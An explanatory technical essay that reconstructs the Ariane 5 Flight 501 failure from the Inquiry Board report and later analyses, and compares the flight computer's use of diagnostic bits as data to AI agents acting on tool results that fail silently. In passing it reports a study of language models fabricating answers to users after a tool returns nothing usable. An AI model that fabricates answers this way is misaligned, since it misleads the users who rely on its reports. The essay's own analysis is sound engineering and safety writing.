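# Ariane 5 Flight 501: diagnostic output read as flight data, and the same fault in AI agents

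## The flight, its control system and tool-using AI agents

Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the first flight of the Ariane 5, a heavy satellite launcher that the European Space Agency (ESA) developed to follow the Ariane 4. It lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on the morning of 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute later. The engines had worked normally. The launcher carried two inertial units, which measure its attitude (the direction it points) and its movement. Both had stopped because of the same software error, and the flight computer then steered by one unit's diagnostic output as if it were flight data.

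Poor visibility delayed the countdown by about an hour. H0, the zero point for the flight times, was the command to ignite the Vulcain main engine at 09:33:59 local time. The two solid boosters lit and the launcher left the ground about 7 seconds later. The following sequence comes from the Inquiry Board's official investigation report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), and ESA's press notice from two days after the launch, *Flight 501 failure* (1996).

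| Time after H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The main engine ignites |
| 7.5 s | The solid boosters ignite and the launcher lifts off |
| Up to 36 s | Normal flight |
| 36.7 s | The backup inertial unit stops; the active one stops about 0.05 s later |
| 37 s | The launcher is at about 3,500 m and Mach 0.7 (857 km/h) |
| 37 to 39 s | The booster nozzles, and slightly later the main engine nozzle, swing to their extreme position |
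| About 39 s | The launcher breaks up, and its self-destruct system fires at an altitude of about 4 km |
| 42 s | The last telemetry reaches the ground |

The nozzles swivel to direct the thrust. Furniss, who covered the loss for the magazine *Flight International*, reported that the booster nozzles could swivel up to 6 degrees. With the nozzles fully deflected, the launcher turned until its axis was more than 20 degrees off the oncoming air. At that speed the sideways load pulled the boosters away from the central stage. The links between them broke, which triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended. The Board found that the destruction was automatic, though some early press coverage said ground staff had blown up the rocket after it strayed off course. Furniss reconciles the two versions by reporting that the launch control centre sent a duplicate command while the on-board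 system was already operating.

Accounts of the flight also measure time from two different points, H0 and lift-off, which came 7.5 seconds later. Furniss has the launcher breaking apart 31.5 seconds after lift-off, which agrees with the Board's figure of 39 seconds after H0. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study from the French computing research institute INRIA, puts the breakup at 39 seconds after lift-off, which should read "after H0".

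The rocket carried Cluster, four identical ESA satellites that were to orbit the Earth together and study how the stream of charged particles from the Sun interacts with the Earth's magnetic field. According to the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I*, the teams had built five units of each of the mission's 11 experiments, one for each satellite and one in reserve. After the loss, they quickly assembled a fifth spacecraft from the reserve units as a stopgap. Negotiations for Cluster II, a full replacement that would copy the lost satellites as closely as possible, lasted until the end of 1996.

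Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about two. Le Lann puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or US$0.37 billion, and also reports a one-year delay to the programme. On the day of the crash, Wilkie (1996), in *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work*, reported that the rocket and payload had cost around £500 million and that neither was insured. That is roughly $760 million at the exchange rate implied in the article. Neither author shows how he arrived at his figure, but Le Lann wrote six months later, so his is probably safer to quote. The $7 billion in Wilkie's headline is the amount ESA's member countries had paid into Ariane 5 over the previous decade, not the loss from the crash.

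### The control loop

The Board calls the flight control system of Ariane 5 a standard design. It begins with the inertial unit, abbreviated SRI in the French-language programme. The unit contains a "strap-down" platform, whose sensors are fixed to the body of the launcher and turn with it. Laser gyros sense rotation and accelerometers sense acceleration. The unit's own computer calculates angles and velocities from these signals and sends them over the databus, the shared line that connects the launcher's electronics.

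The flight computer, or OBC (On-Board Computer), is at the other end of the databus. It runs the flight program, which uses data from the inertial unit to calculate where the nozzles should point. Its commands go to servovalves, which drive the hydraulic actuators that move the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. The thrust then turns the launcher, the inertial unit measures the new attitude, and the cycle starts again.

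Such a loop continuously corrects small disturbances, provided that the measurements are sound. If the data show that the launcher has tipped to one side, the flight computer swings the nozzles to push it back. If the launcher has not tipped, the same command pushes it off course, and only the next measurement from the inertial unit could reveal the mistake. No other equipment on board could supply these measurements. The Board concluded that with both inertial units out of action, correct attitude and guidance information was unobtainable and the loss of the mission was inevitable.

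Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, running in parallel, in case one was lost. One was active and the other was on hot standby, meaning that it was already running and could take over at once. If the flight computer detected that the active unit had failed, it was to switch to the other, provided that the other was working properly. The flight computer and several other parts of the control system were also duplicated. This arrangement protects well against components that wear out or break by chance, since two such breakdowns in the same half minute are very unlikely. On Flight 501, the same oversized number stopped both units, the backup first.

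The inertial units also had practically the same design as those already flying on Ariane 4. The Board notes that this was particularly true of the software.

### The Inquiry Board and its evidence

ESA and the French space agency CNES, which managed the Ariane 5 programme for ESA, appointed an Inquiry Board within days of the loss. Jacques-Louis Lions of the French Academy of Sciences chaired the Board, and its eight other members came from research institutes, a university, defence bodies and the space industry. According to ESA's *Measures taken after first Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), the Board was to determine the causes, judge whether the earlier tests had been appropriate, and recommend corrections. It started work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July.

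ESA described the Board as independent, but it had ties to the launcher's makers. Daimler-Benz Aerospace, which supplied the flight computers according to Furniss, had a member on the Board. Matra Marconi Space, which built the equipment bay that housed the computers, had a member on the technical committee that assisted the Board. These ties are more relevant to how the report assigns responsibility than to its account of the flight, because the physical evidence for what happened in the air is unusually good.

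Investigators had telemetry up to H0 + 42 seconds, along with radar tracks, films and infrared images, and this data led them to the inertial units almost at once. But the system could transmit details of an inertial unit's failure only for whichever of the two failed first, which was the backup. The details for the active unit, whose output the flight computer was using, existed only in that unit's own memory, somewhere in about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad. Search teams found both units. Before shutting down, each had stored the circumstances of its failure in an EEPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, and investigators read them out.

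The Board then compared the memory contents with the software code and found them consistent. Engineers also ran the inertial unit's software on the ground with Flight 501's actual trajectory as input, and the same chain of events followed. The Board therefore considered its account established "beyond reasonable doubt". That seems fair for the sequence inside the inertial units, where the record from the wreckage and the ground test agree. Le Lann disputes the Board's view of the underlying cause but adopts its sequence of events. He worked from the published report, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

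The Board examined only the failure and the systems connected with it, not the whole launcher, and it consulted the telemetry without evaluating all of it. The hydraulic pressure at the main engine nozzle began to oscillate about ten times a second at H0 + 22 seconds. The Board only partly explained this oscillation, which in its opinion had no bearing on the loss. A more detailed Technical Report went only to a restricted group. The public report describes the diagnostic bit pattern that the failed unit put on the databus in place of part of the flight data, but it does not include the bits themselves or the layout of the message that carried them.

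### How an AI agent uses tools

The launcher and an AI agent are comparable in that both have a receiver that acts on whatever appears where data should be.

An AI agent is a language model, a program that continues the text it receives, together with other programs it can call on, known as tools. A tool might be a weather service or a company's customer database. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model writes a structured request, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the input for it. In an example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a tool named get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA". After the result comes back, the model writes that the city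 has 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy skies. The model cannot measure the temperature itself, so it depends on the tool for that figure, much as the flight computer depended on the inertial unit for an angle.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines it as the code that runs the agent's tool calls, while OpenAI uses the word for the core loop and execution logic of its coding agent, Codex. The harness first sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer. A single turn may contain hundreds of calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex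 agent loop*, and each one adds to the text. An early tool result can therefore influence many later steps, as long as it remains within the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A tool result commonly has two parts that matter when a tool fails. The status field reports whether the call succeeded, and the content, which some authors call the payload, is meant to hold the requested data. Web services use numerical status codes, such as 200 for success and 500 for a server error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies a format in which the harness can mark a tool result as failed with a field named is_error.

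*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies what models tell users when a tool has returned nothing usable. Its central distinction, between signalled and unsignalled failures, depends on the status field in the tool's reply. In a signalled failure, such as a timeout, the status field shows that the call did not succeed. In an unsignalled failure, it shows success, or something like success, although the content is empty, redacted, corrupted, cut short or otherwise invalid. Suppose a user asks for the balance of a bank account. If the tool returns the status "error" because the bank's server took too long, the failure is signalled. In one of the study's test cases, the tool returns the status "ok" but the balance field contains the characters #Zx!!, so the failure is unsignalled.

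Ordinary services produce such replies too. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which presents software components for making agents more robust, gives the example of a service that returns the code "200 OK" with the message "Service under maintenance". A person would see that this is a notice about the service, but a program that checks only the code would treat the call as successful.

Dip and colleagues study a form of the fault that is harder to spot. An agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions, but the catalogue's documentation misnames one of the search filters. The catalogue ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts every sample that meets the other condition, and returns that number with the code 200. The number looks ordinary, so the agent cannot detect the error by inspecting the reply. It has to send the catalogue further queries.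 For example, it can count the samples with the ignored condition, with its opposite and with neither, then check whether the first two counts add up to the third.

There is no settled term for failures that produce no error signal. Dip and colleagues call them silent and the toolkit's developers call them soft, while *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) classes timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters as loud and silently corrupted data as quiet. All three make much the same distinction, but the unsignalled group includes both the #Zx!! that a reader could recognise as rubbish and the plausible count that nobody could tell was wrong from the reply alone.

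## How a number out of range stopped the inertial unit

The failure in the inertial units began with an instruction to copy a number from a large format into a small one. The number came from a procedure that prepares the unit before launch, and it was not needed in flight. According to the Inquiry Board, the number was too large for the small format, and the code did not handle that case. The processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation, and the unit stopped.

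### Two number formats

Computers store numbers as rows of bits, each 0 or 1, and the format determines which number a row represents. A 16-bit signed integer is a whole number, positive or negative, stored in 16 bits. Sixteen bits can form 2^16 = 65,536 patterns. Half represent negative numbers and half represent zero and the positive numbers, so the format covers −32,768 to 32,767.

A 64-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent, which sets the position of the point. The usual format gives about 16 significant digits and can represent values up to about 10^308. It suits calculations that combine very large and very small quantities.

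To convert a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, a program drops or rounds off the fraction and writes the remaining whole number in 16 bits. This works only if that number lies within the integer's range. Two illustrative values, neither of them from the flight, show the difference:

- 20,000.4 becomes 20,000, which the computer writes as 0100 1110 0010 0000. The conversion loses 0.4, which rarely matters.
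- 40,000.4 becomes 40,000, which is 7,233 above the limit. In plain binary it is 1001 1100 0100 0000. That also takes 16 bits, but in a signed integer a leading 1 means that the number is negative.

The outcome in the second case depends on the programmer, the language and the processor. There are three common possibilities.

| Treatment | Result for 40,000.4 | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
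| Wrap-around | −25,536 (40,000 minus 65,536) | It continues with an ordinary-looking number that has the wrong sign |
| Clamping | 32,767, the nearest value that fits | It continues with a number that is too small but has the right sign |
| Exception | No number | It jumps to code written for this case, or stops if there is none |

Wrap-around gives no sign of failure, since −25,536 looks like an ordinary value. Clamping limits the size of the error, but it goes unnoticed unless the program records it. An exception makes the fault visible at once, so it is the safest choice during development, but it can be the most dangerous one in flight if nobody has written code to handle it.

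On Flight 501, the conversion raised an exception, which the Board calls an Operand Error. The code was written in Ada, a programming language common in aerospace. Garlington (1997) points out in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that Ada does not always raise an exception for an out-of-range conversion. It does so when its built-in checks are on. Otherwise the result depends on the hardware, though 16-bit machines will usually interrupt the program anyway.

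The Board does not explain why the program converted this number. Garlington, who wrote flight control software for military aircraft, notes that engineers commonly use such conversions to send internal results over a 16-bit databus, and he thinks that is a likely reason here. In *Logiciels*, a talk to a management seminar, the French computer scientist Berry (1996) said that the software saved the value in permanent memory so that an interrupted countdown could resume from it. Both men relied on the published report, and either explanation could be right. Berry also gives the original format as 32-bit floating point, but the Board, which examined the code, says it was 64-bit.

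The limit of 32,767 is easy to misread as a speed. When the units stopped, the whole launcher was moving at only about 238 metres per second, so the number that overflowed cannot have been its horizontal velocity in metres per second. Programs often scale a quantity before storing it, so that the expected range fills the available integers. Garlington gives an example with invented figures, in which a range from −25.0 to 25.0 is spread over the integers from −32,768 to 32,767:

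integer = (value + 25) / 50 × 65,535 − 32,768

A value of 20.0, which he labels as the maximum for Ariane 4, becomes 26,214. A value of 30.0 would become about 39,320, which is above the 16-bit signed limit of 32,767. The real scale for Flight 501 is not public, so nobody outside the programme can convert that limit into a speed.

### BH and the alignment function

The number was a variable named BH, for Horizontal Bias, in the alignment function. Before launch, this function gives the inertial unit a starting point for its measurements by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the rotation of the Earth. The Earth turns only 15 degrees an hour, and the function needs elaborate mathematical filtering to extract these directions from the sensor signals. On the earlier Arianes, a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more.

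The alignment function works only while the launcher stands still in a known position. Any movement the sensors register then, apart from the Earth's own, must be a sensor error, which the function can estimate and correct. The Board describes BH as an indicator of alignment precision over time, related to the horizontal velocity that the platform senses. On the pad the true horizontal velocity is zero, so any other reading indicates how far off the alignment is.

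The public report gives no formula for BH, but a small calculation shows the kind of error involved. If the unit's computed vertical is wrong by a hundredth of a degree, the unit registers part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.0017 metres per second squared. After 100 seconds, a stationary rocket would appear to be moving sideways at about 17 centimetres per second.

After lift-off, the launcher really is moving sideways, and the alignment function processes that movement as if it were sensor error. The Board considered alignment "totally disrupted" under these conditions. BH grew because Ariane 5 was gaining horizontal speed as planned, and its value no longer indicated how good the alignment was.

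Le Lann gives BH a much larger role. In his 1996 case study, he writes that the unit sent BH to the flight computer, where it determined the commands to the nozzles. The Board found that the alignment software computed meaningful results only before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. The Board's account is better supported, since Le Lann had only its report to work from. His later note in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* also counts against his earlier statement. He reports that flights 502 and 503, the next two Ariane 5 flights, flew with the alignment task switched off after lift-off, which would have been impossible if the launcher needed BH to steer.

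The disagreement affects what handling the overflow differently would have achieved. If BH had determined the nozzle commands, wrap-around would have given the flight computer a number with the wrong sign, and the launcher might have been lost anyway. By the Board's account, either −25,536 or 32,767 would have been harmless, because nothing in flight depended on BH.

### A requirement from Ariane 4

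The function was still running in flight because earlier Ariane launchers had to allow for late holds (interruptions of the countdown). On Ariane 4, the inertial unit entered flight mode 9 seconds before zero. At 5 seconds before zero, the launcher began operations that would take several hours to reset. After a hold between these two moments, the launcher might still launch soon afterwards if the inertial unit was still aligned. If the crew had to repeat the normal alignment, a short launch window could close before they finished.

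The designers therefore kept the alignment function running for the first 50 seconds of flight mode, a figure based on the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control of the launcher after a hold. If there was no hold, the function continued into the flight. The requirement was more than ten years old when Ariane 5 flew. The Board calls such a hold "rather unlikely", but the feature had been useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

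Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. Its inertial units entered flight mode 3 seconds before H0, so 50 seconds of alignment would have ended at H0 + 47 seconds. The first unit stopped at H0 + 36.7 seconds, with about 10 seconds of alignment left to run.

Lift-off came at H0 + 7.5 seconds, so alignment was scheduled to continue for 39.5 seconds of flight, which agrees with the Board's figure of about 40 seconds. The October 1996 SIAM News summary *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* instead places the start of flight mode 3 seconds before lift-off. The function would then have run for 47 seconds of flight, which does not match the article's own figure of 40 seconds.

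The project kept the function on Ariane 5 for "commonality", so that the two launchers could share the same software. The Board presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless the change was proven necessary. Berry says people also thought it simpler and safer to leave the code running after lift-off than to stop it. He did not know where that analysis came from, but added that it was not necessarily stupid. Switching off a function in flight can itself go wrong, and this one had repeatedly run without trouble at the start of Ariane 4 flights.

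The countdown requirement did not call for alignment after lift-off, when a hold was no longer possible. The Board questioned running alignment in flight even on launchers that still needed the late-hold feature. Its first recommendation was to switch the alignment function off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it.

### Why the conversion had no protection

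To protect a conversion, programmers add code that tests the number beforehand or catches the exception afterwards, then supplies a value so the software can continue. This code takes processor time. The Board was told that some conversions were left unprotected because the programme had set a maximum workload of 80% for the inertial unit's computer.

The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception, paying particular attention to conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. They found seven variables that could cause an Operand Error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision jointly.

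The limit on processor load explains why the engineers wanted to avoid unnecessary checks, but not why they left out the check on BH in particular. That decision depended on the judgement about BH's range. The Board does not give the computer's actual load or the processor time needed to protect the other three variables, so it is impossible to tell whether all seven checks would have fitted within the 80%. Le Lann asks how the 80% limit was chosen, which the published report does not explain. Berry objects that if the aim was to save processor time on Ariane 5, removing the useless function would have saved more than omitting some of its checks.

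The judgement about BH was reasonable for a launcher on the pad, where the value stays small. But the Board found that when the designers decided against protection, they had not analysed or fully understood what values BH could take if alignment continued after lift-off. The design would have been safe if it had either protected BH or stopped the alignment function at lift-off.

There was no direct explanation in the source code of why the three variables were left unprotected, so later readers had little chance of noticing the assumption. The Board thought the volume of project documents had also obscured it from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended to hide it.

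A check of this kind is harder to write than it looks in hindsight. In 1997 Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer, who advocated writing such conditions explicitly into programs, proposed one requiring that BH be no greater than a stated maximum. Garlington found two faults in it. Their example converted one integer to another, whereas the flight software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. It also had no lower limit, so a value of −40,000 would have passed the check and then caused the same overflow at the other end of the range. Setting the maximum correctly would also have required accounting for any scaling and knowing how fast the launcher would move.

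### The two trajectories

The correct range for BH depended on the rocket's trajectory. Le Lann distinguishes variables internal to a program, whose range a programmer can set, from those that depend on the outside world, as BH did. The designers had assumed that BH would stay within about ±32,768 (2^15), but nobody could confirm this from the code alone. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification.

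The assumption was sound on Ariane 4. The Board found that BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight and stayed below it by an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

A rough estimate of the margin on Ariane 4 assumes that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity and that this velocity grows steadily from lift-off. Ariane 5 reached the limit about 29 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity grew one fifth as fast, would have taken about 146 seconds. The alignment function stopped after about 40 seconds of flight, when BH on Ariane 4 would have been at roughly 27% of the limit. If the velocity instead grew with the square of the time, to allow for a launcher that starts almost vertically and then tilts over, the figure would be about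 38%. Both estimates are consistent with the designers' belief that the margin was wide. They suggest that BH could have reached about three times its usual maximum on Ariane 4 without causing trouble, but Ariane 5 exceeded that level.

Ariane 4's good record made the software look safer than it was for the new launcher. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) examines when past service can justify using a component in a new setting. It models software as a fixed mapping from input sequences to outputs, where only a small minority of sequences produce wrong outputs. A long run without failures is evidence that the software seldom receives those faulty sequences, but only for inputs like the ones it has already received. If the new launcher flies differently, the inputs change and the old record no longer applies.

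Schäbe and Braband also show how little flight experience there was with the inertial software. They count 116 Ariane 4 flights between 1988 and 2003, three of which failed, and assume that the software worked correctly on all of them. At an hour per flight, that is 116 hours. The lowest safety level in the international standard they discuss would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The alignment function ran for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or about 77 minutes in total, and many of those flights took place after Flight 501 in June 1996.

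Even many more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because none of the rocket's trajectories took BH beyond the limit. Ariane 5's trajectory, not chance, caused the overflow, as the ground test with Flight 501's data confirmed.

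## How the unit's diagnostic output became a steering command

The overflow occurred in a function that nobody needed after lift-off, and the Inquiry Board describes both inertial units as "still healthy" when they switched off. By the Board's analysis, the overflow ended the flight only because of how the specification required the units to respond to it.

### The specified response to an exception

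The system specification prescribed the same response to any kind of exception in the inertial unit:

1. Indicate the failure on the databus.
2. Store the circumstances of the failure in permanent memory.
3. Shut down the unit's processor.

These steps suit a processor with a damaged circuit. The failure notice lets the flight computer switch to the other unit, the stored record helps engineers find the defect, and the shutdown keeps the damaged processor from sending wrong angles. The Board attributes the design to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The units' supplier had simply followed its specification.

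When the alignment function overflows, the processor can still be working and the angles it calculates elsewhere in the program can still be correct. But the prescribed response was the same whichever function had failed, so an error in a function with no use in flight also ended the attitude calculation, which the launcher needed. The Board later recommended that engineers consider confining exceptions to the task in which they occur.

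The Board singles out the shutdown as the step that "finally proved fatal", because the unit could not usefully restart in flight. Once the processor has stopped, the attitude is too difficult to recalculate. The difficulty comes from the way such a unit works. Its gyros sense how fast the launcher is turning, not which way it points. The unit starts from the attitude it found on the launch pad and adds up every rotation since then. For a single axis, the calculation is:

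attitude now = attitude at the start + sum of (rotation rate × time step)

The Ariane unit worked on a base period of 1 millisecond. It calculated the launcher's orientation by adding up gyro readings, so if the processor stopped, the sum would stop too while the launcher kept turning. If the launcher turned at 4 degrees per second and the processor took half a second to restart, the sum would be 2 degrees short, and later gyro readings would not correct it. The unit calculated velocity by adding up accelerations, so that sum would miss the same half second.

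The unit could not repeat its alignment either, because alignment works only while the launcher stands still. In flight, the accelerometers measure the engines' thrust, which points along the launcher however it is tilted, so their readings no longer indicate the vertical.

### From the databus to the nozzles

Flight control had worked normally up to this point. The guidance function had been active since H0 + 25.7 seconds, when the launcher reached a set velocity, according to de Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5*, a February 1997 ESA article on the failure and the preparations for the next flight. Guidance calculates the direction the launcher should take, and the control loop turns the launcher that way.

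At about H0 + 36.75 seconds, the active inertial unit stopped. Part of the data it transmitted was now a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer read as flight data. The flight program used this pattern to calculate an attitude deviation that had not occurred, then commanded the nozzles to make a large correction.

Furniss reported that the booster nozzles received the order to swing to their limit 2 seconds before the launcher broke apart. The Board put the breakup at H0 + 39 seconds, which places the order at H0 + 37 seconds, roughly a quarter of a second after the active unit stopped. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that only a few of the system's 72-millisecond data cycles passed between the failure and the order.

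A nozzle angled at 6 degrees directs about a tenth of its thrust sideways (sin 6° ≈ 0.105). That force acts at the tail and turns the launcher. The angle of attack (the angle between the launcher's axis and the oncoming air) passed 20 degrees within about two seconds. At 238 metres per second and an altitude of 3,500 metres, the pressure of the oncoming air is about 24 kilopascals, assuming standard air density. This is like a weight of about 2.5 tonnes on each square metre facing the flow, and the launcher's side was now exposed to the flow.

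With the unit's processor stopped, no measurement of this real rotation reached the flight computer, so nothing corrected the false correction.

Investigators understood part of this before the Board started work on 13 June. On 12 June, *Ariane V update* (Garlington, 1996) relayed a statement that Jean-Michel Desobeau, director of engineering at the launch company Arianespace, had made to the magazine *Aviation Week*. He said that the on-board computer "received or self-generated bad attitude information". The Board later found that the computer had received it.

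### A worked example with invented values

The mistake is possible because the meaning of bits depends on how the receiver reads them. The receiver uses an agreed layout that assigns each position in a message to a quantity. The values in this example are invented, except for the 6-degree nozzle limit and the 72-millisecond cycle.

Suppose one 16-bit word in the inertial unit's message holds the launcher's tilt from the vertical. The scale spreads the range from −180 to 180 degrees over the signed integers:

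angle = integer × 180 / 32,768

Suppose also that a failing unit puts a failure code in the same word. The first eight bits give the type of fault, and the last eight give the part of the program where it occurred.

| Word on the databus | As a failure code | As a signed integer | As an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 0101 1100 0011 (last good measurement) | Not a code | 1,475 | 8.10° |
| 0001 0010 0000 0101 (failure code A) | Fault type 18 in part 5 | 4,613 | 25.34° |
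| 0000 0110 0110 0110 (failure code B) | Fault type 6 in part 102 | 1,638 | 9.00° |

The flight plan calls for a tilt of 8.0 degrees. In this simplified version, the flight program turns the nozzles by one degree for each degree of deviation, up to a limit of 6 degrees. The last good measurement leads to a correction of 0.1 degrees. If code A replaces that measurement, the flight program calculates a deviation of 17.3 degrees and orders the full 6 degrees, although the launcher is still within a fraction of a degree of its planned attitude at that point.

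Code B leads to a correction of only 1 degree, but the reading stays at 9.00 degrees however far the launcher turns. The nozzles therefore stay at 1 degree, and the launcher turns faster and faster. This failure would take longer to become visible, and the commands would look ordinary at first.

The two codes also differ in how easily a receiver could catch them. A check that the angle lies between −180 and 180 degrees would accept both. A check on the rate of change would catch code A, since a jump from 8.10 to 25.34 degrees within one 72-millisecond cycle implies rotation at about 240 degrees per second. Code B implies about 12.5 degrees per second, which a loose limit might allow. A separate status field would catch both codes if the flight program read it before using the angle and had instructions for what to do next.

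### A fault on each side of the databus

On Flight 501, the inertial unit sent a diagnostic report about itself where the flight computer expected flight data, and the flight computer had no effective check against this. Peter Ladkin, in a paper from the University of Bielefeld (1998), describes the outcome as "garbage in, garbage out". He also argues that the faulty guidance computations were the direct cause, as accident investigators normally use the term. The phrase fits the flight program's arithmetic, which may have been correct for the numbers it received, but it is less helpful for understanding the flight computer's design because it treats accepting bad input as normal.

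In Le Lann's list of design faults, DES3 concerns both the inertial units and the flight computers. He infers that the designers had assumed, without writing it down, that a failed unit would fall silent, which he calls "crash-only" behaviour. Instead, the units issued error messages. To avoid such confusion, he argues, engineers should list every kind of event that can reach a computer and assign each one to a task. The flight computer would then have had one task to run the flight program and another to handle exception messages. A failed unit's messages would have gone to the exception task, and the flight program would have received nothing from that unit.

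Fault DES4, which concerns only the flight computers, is that nobody had proved that a correctly working flight computer would give the nozzle-control task correct inputs when some of the values from the inertial units were faulty. Le Lann's remedy is an error-masking algorithm such as majority voting, in which the computer compares the values from several units and keeps the one most of them agree on. Ariane 5 had two units, which cannot form a majority when they disagree, so voting would have required at least a third.

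He adds that this checking would have compensated for the missing check on BH, the alignment variable that overflowed. That is wrong for Flight 501, because the overflow made each inertial unit shut itself down, and a check in the flight computer could not have kept either of them running.

Le Lann could not confirm from the published report that the flight computer lacked a separate task for error messages, but ESA's later corrections lend DES3 some support. De Dalmau and Gigou report that the programme had treated each piece of equipment as a whole and had not studied its embedded software in the same detail. As a result, engineers knew too little about how that software affected other software in the launcher. For the next flight, the programme planned a catalogue of all information likely to pass over the databus between the flight computer and the equipment. This is close to the list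 Le Lann wanted, and it suggests that the project had no adequate list before the loss.

The Board gave the flight computer much less attention in its public report. It reviewed the computer and the flight program for other weaknesses and reported none related to the failure. It made 14 recommendations but did not directly ask for a flight program that can distinguish a failure report from flight data. The closest recommendation was to verify the range of every internal or communication variable, but a range check would miss a code that happens to read as a possible angle. The Board also asked the project team to propose solutions to "potential problems" in the flight computer's software, for outside experts to review. It put the results of its own review in the restricted Technical Report.

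Karsten Loer sets out the two sides more evenly in his analysis. He prepared a why-because graph from the events and states in the Board's report, according to *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web page that collects analyses of the loss. This kind of graph works backwards from an accident and links each event to the factors without which it would not have happened.

Loer's graph gives two causes for the nozzle commands. The flight computer detected an imaginary deviation from the flight path, and it could not switch to the backup unit, which had already stopped. The graph traces the imaginary deviation to improper data from the active unit, then to the flight computer reading a bit pattern as flight data, and then to the unit sending that pattern. It also lists the specifications of both the flight computer and the inertial unit as causes of the deviation. On this account, the nozzles would not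 have swung if the inertial unit's specification had kept it from sending the pattern, or if the flight computer's specification had made it reject the pattern.

The graph stops at the two specifications. The Board's remarks about the programme's culture help explain the inertial unit's specification, but its public report contains no comparable explanation for the flight computer's.

### What the public report leaves out

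The public report does not include the bits of the pattern or identify the fields they filled. The pattern probably filled at least one field used to calculate attitude, since the flight program calculated a false attitude deviation. The other fields may have held good values, old values or nothing useful.

Later accounts sometimes give more detail than the evidence supports. In *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on particle accelerators, Carrone (2016) writes that the unit started a "memory dump", a copy of its memory contents for later diagnosis. The Board describes the message neither as a memory dump, which would normally fill many data words, nor as a failure code, which might fill only one. Carrone also writes that the first computer passed control to its twin before the twin shut down, but the backup actually stopped first, so his wording is weak evidence about the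 message.

It is also unclear how long the flight computer could read the pattern. The specification required the unit to report its failure and then shut down, so its processor could not keep producing new messages. The flight computer may have reread the same words in every cycle, or it may have acted on a single reading and kept the result. The time between the active unit's failure and the breakup was about 31 cycles of 72 milliseconds each.

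The Board's report does not say what the flight computer was supposed to do when neither unit worked, and this is its most important omission. The specification required a failing unit to indicate its failure on the databus, and the Board writes that the active unit had declared a failure but that the flight computer "could not switch" to the backup. This wording suggests that the flight program detected the failure and checked the backup, which had also failed. The program may then have kept reading the active unit because its designers had given it no instructions for losing both. Alternatively, the failure notice may have been in a form that the program did not recognise, and "could not switch" may mean only that no working backup existed.

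Three months after the Board reported, Harris (1996) asked in *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, a post to an online discussion among programmers, why the flight computer still used data from a component that it had identified as failed. Harris, a senior engineer at a company that built training simulators, considered this gap in the report even more important than the overflow. He assumed that the flight computer had registered the failures, which is reasonable, but the public report does not confirm it. The flight program may have registered the failure but had no usable response, or it may not have recognised the failure notice. A designer would have to fix the first problem by specifying what to do after a double failure, and the second by making the notice recognisable.

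Some of the missing information may be in a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, reports that the paper contains relevant information that was not in the Board's report.

### If the flight computer had rejected the pattern

Rejecting the pattern would have prevented the false correction, but it would not have given the flight computer an attitude to steer by. The Board considered the loss inevitable once the second unit stopped, before the flight computer had misread anything. Le Lann, who disputes much of the Board's analysis, also concludes that separate tasks for flight data and error messages would not have prevented the loss. Neither calculates how the launcher would have flown without the false command, so their conclusion depends on what a flight computer could do without inertial data.

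The on-board computer could have held the nozzles where they were. The launcher had been flying normally, so this would have been nearly right for a moment. But the launcher was only half a minute into its flight to orbit, and a gust or a small difference in thrust between the boosters would have started a turn that no instrument would have reported. Suppose the turn had an angular acceleration of 0.1 degrees per second squared, an invented but modest figure. The launcher would have been 5 degrees off after 10 seconds and 20 degrees off after 20 seconds (angle = ½ × 0.1 × time²). It would probably have turned faster once the air began to push on its side.

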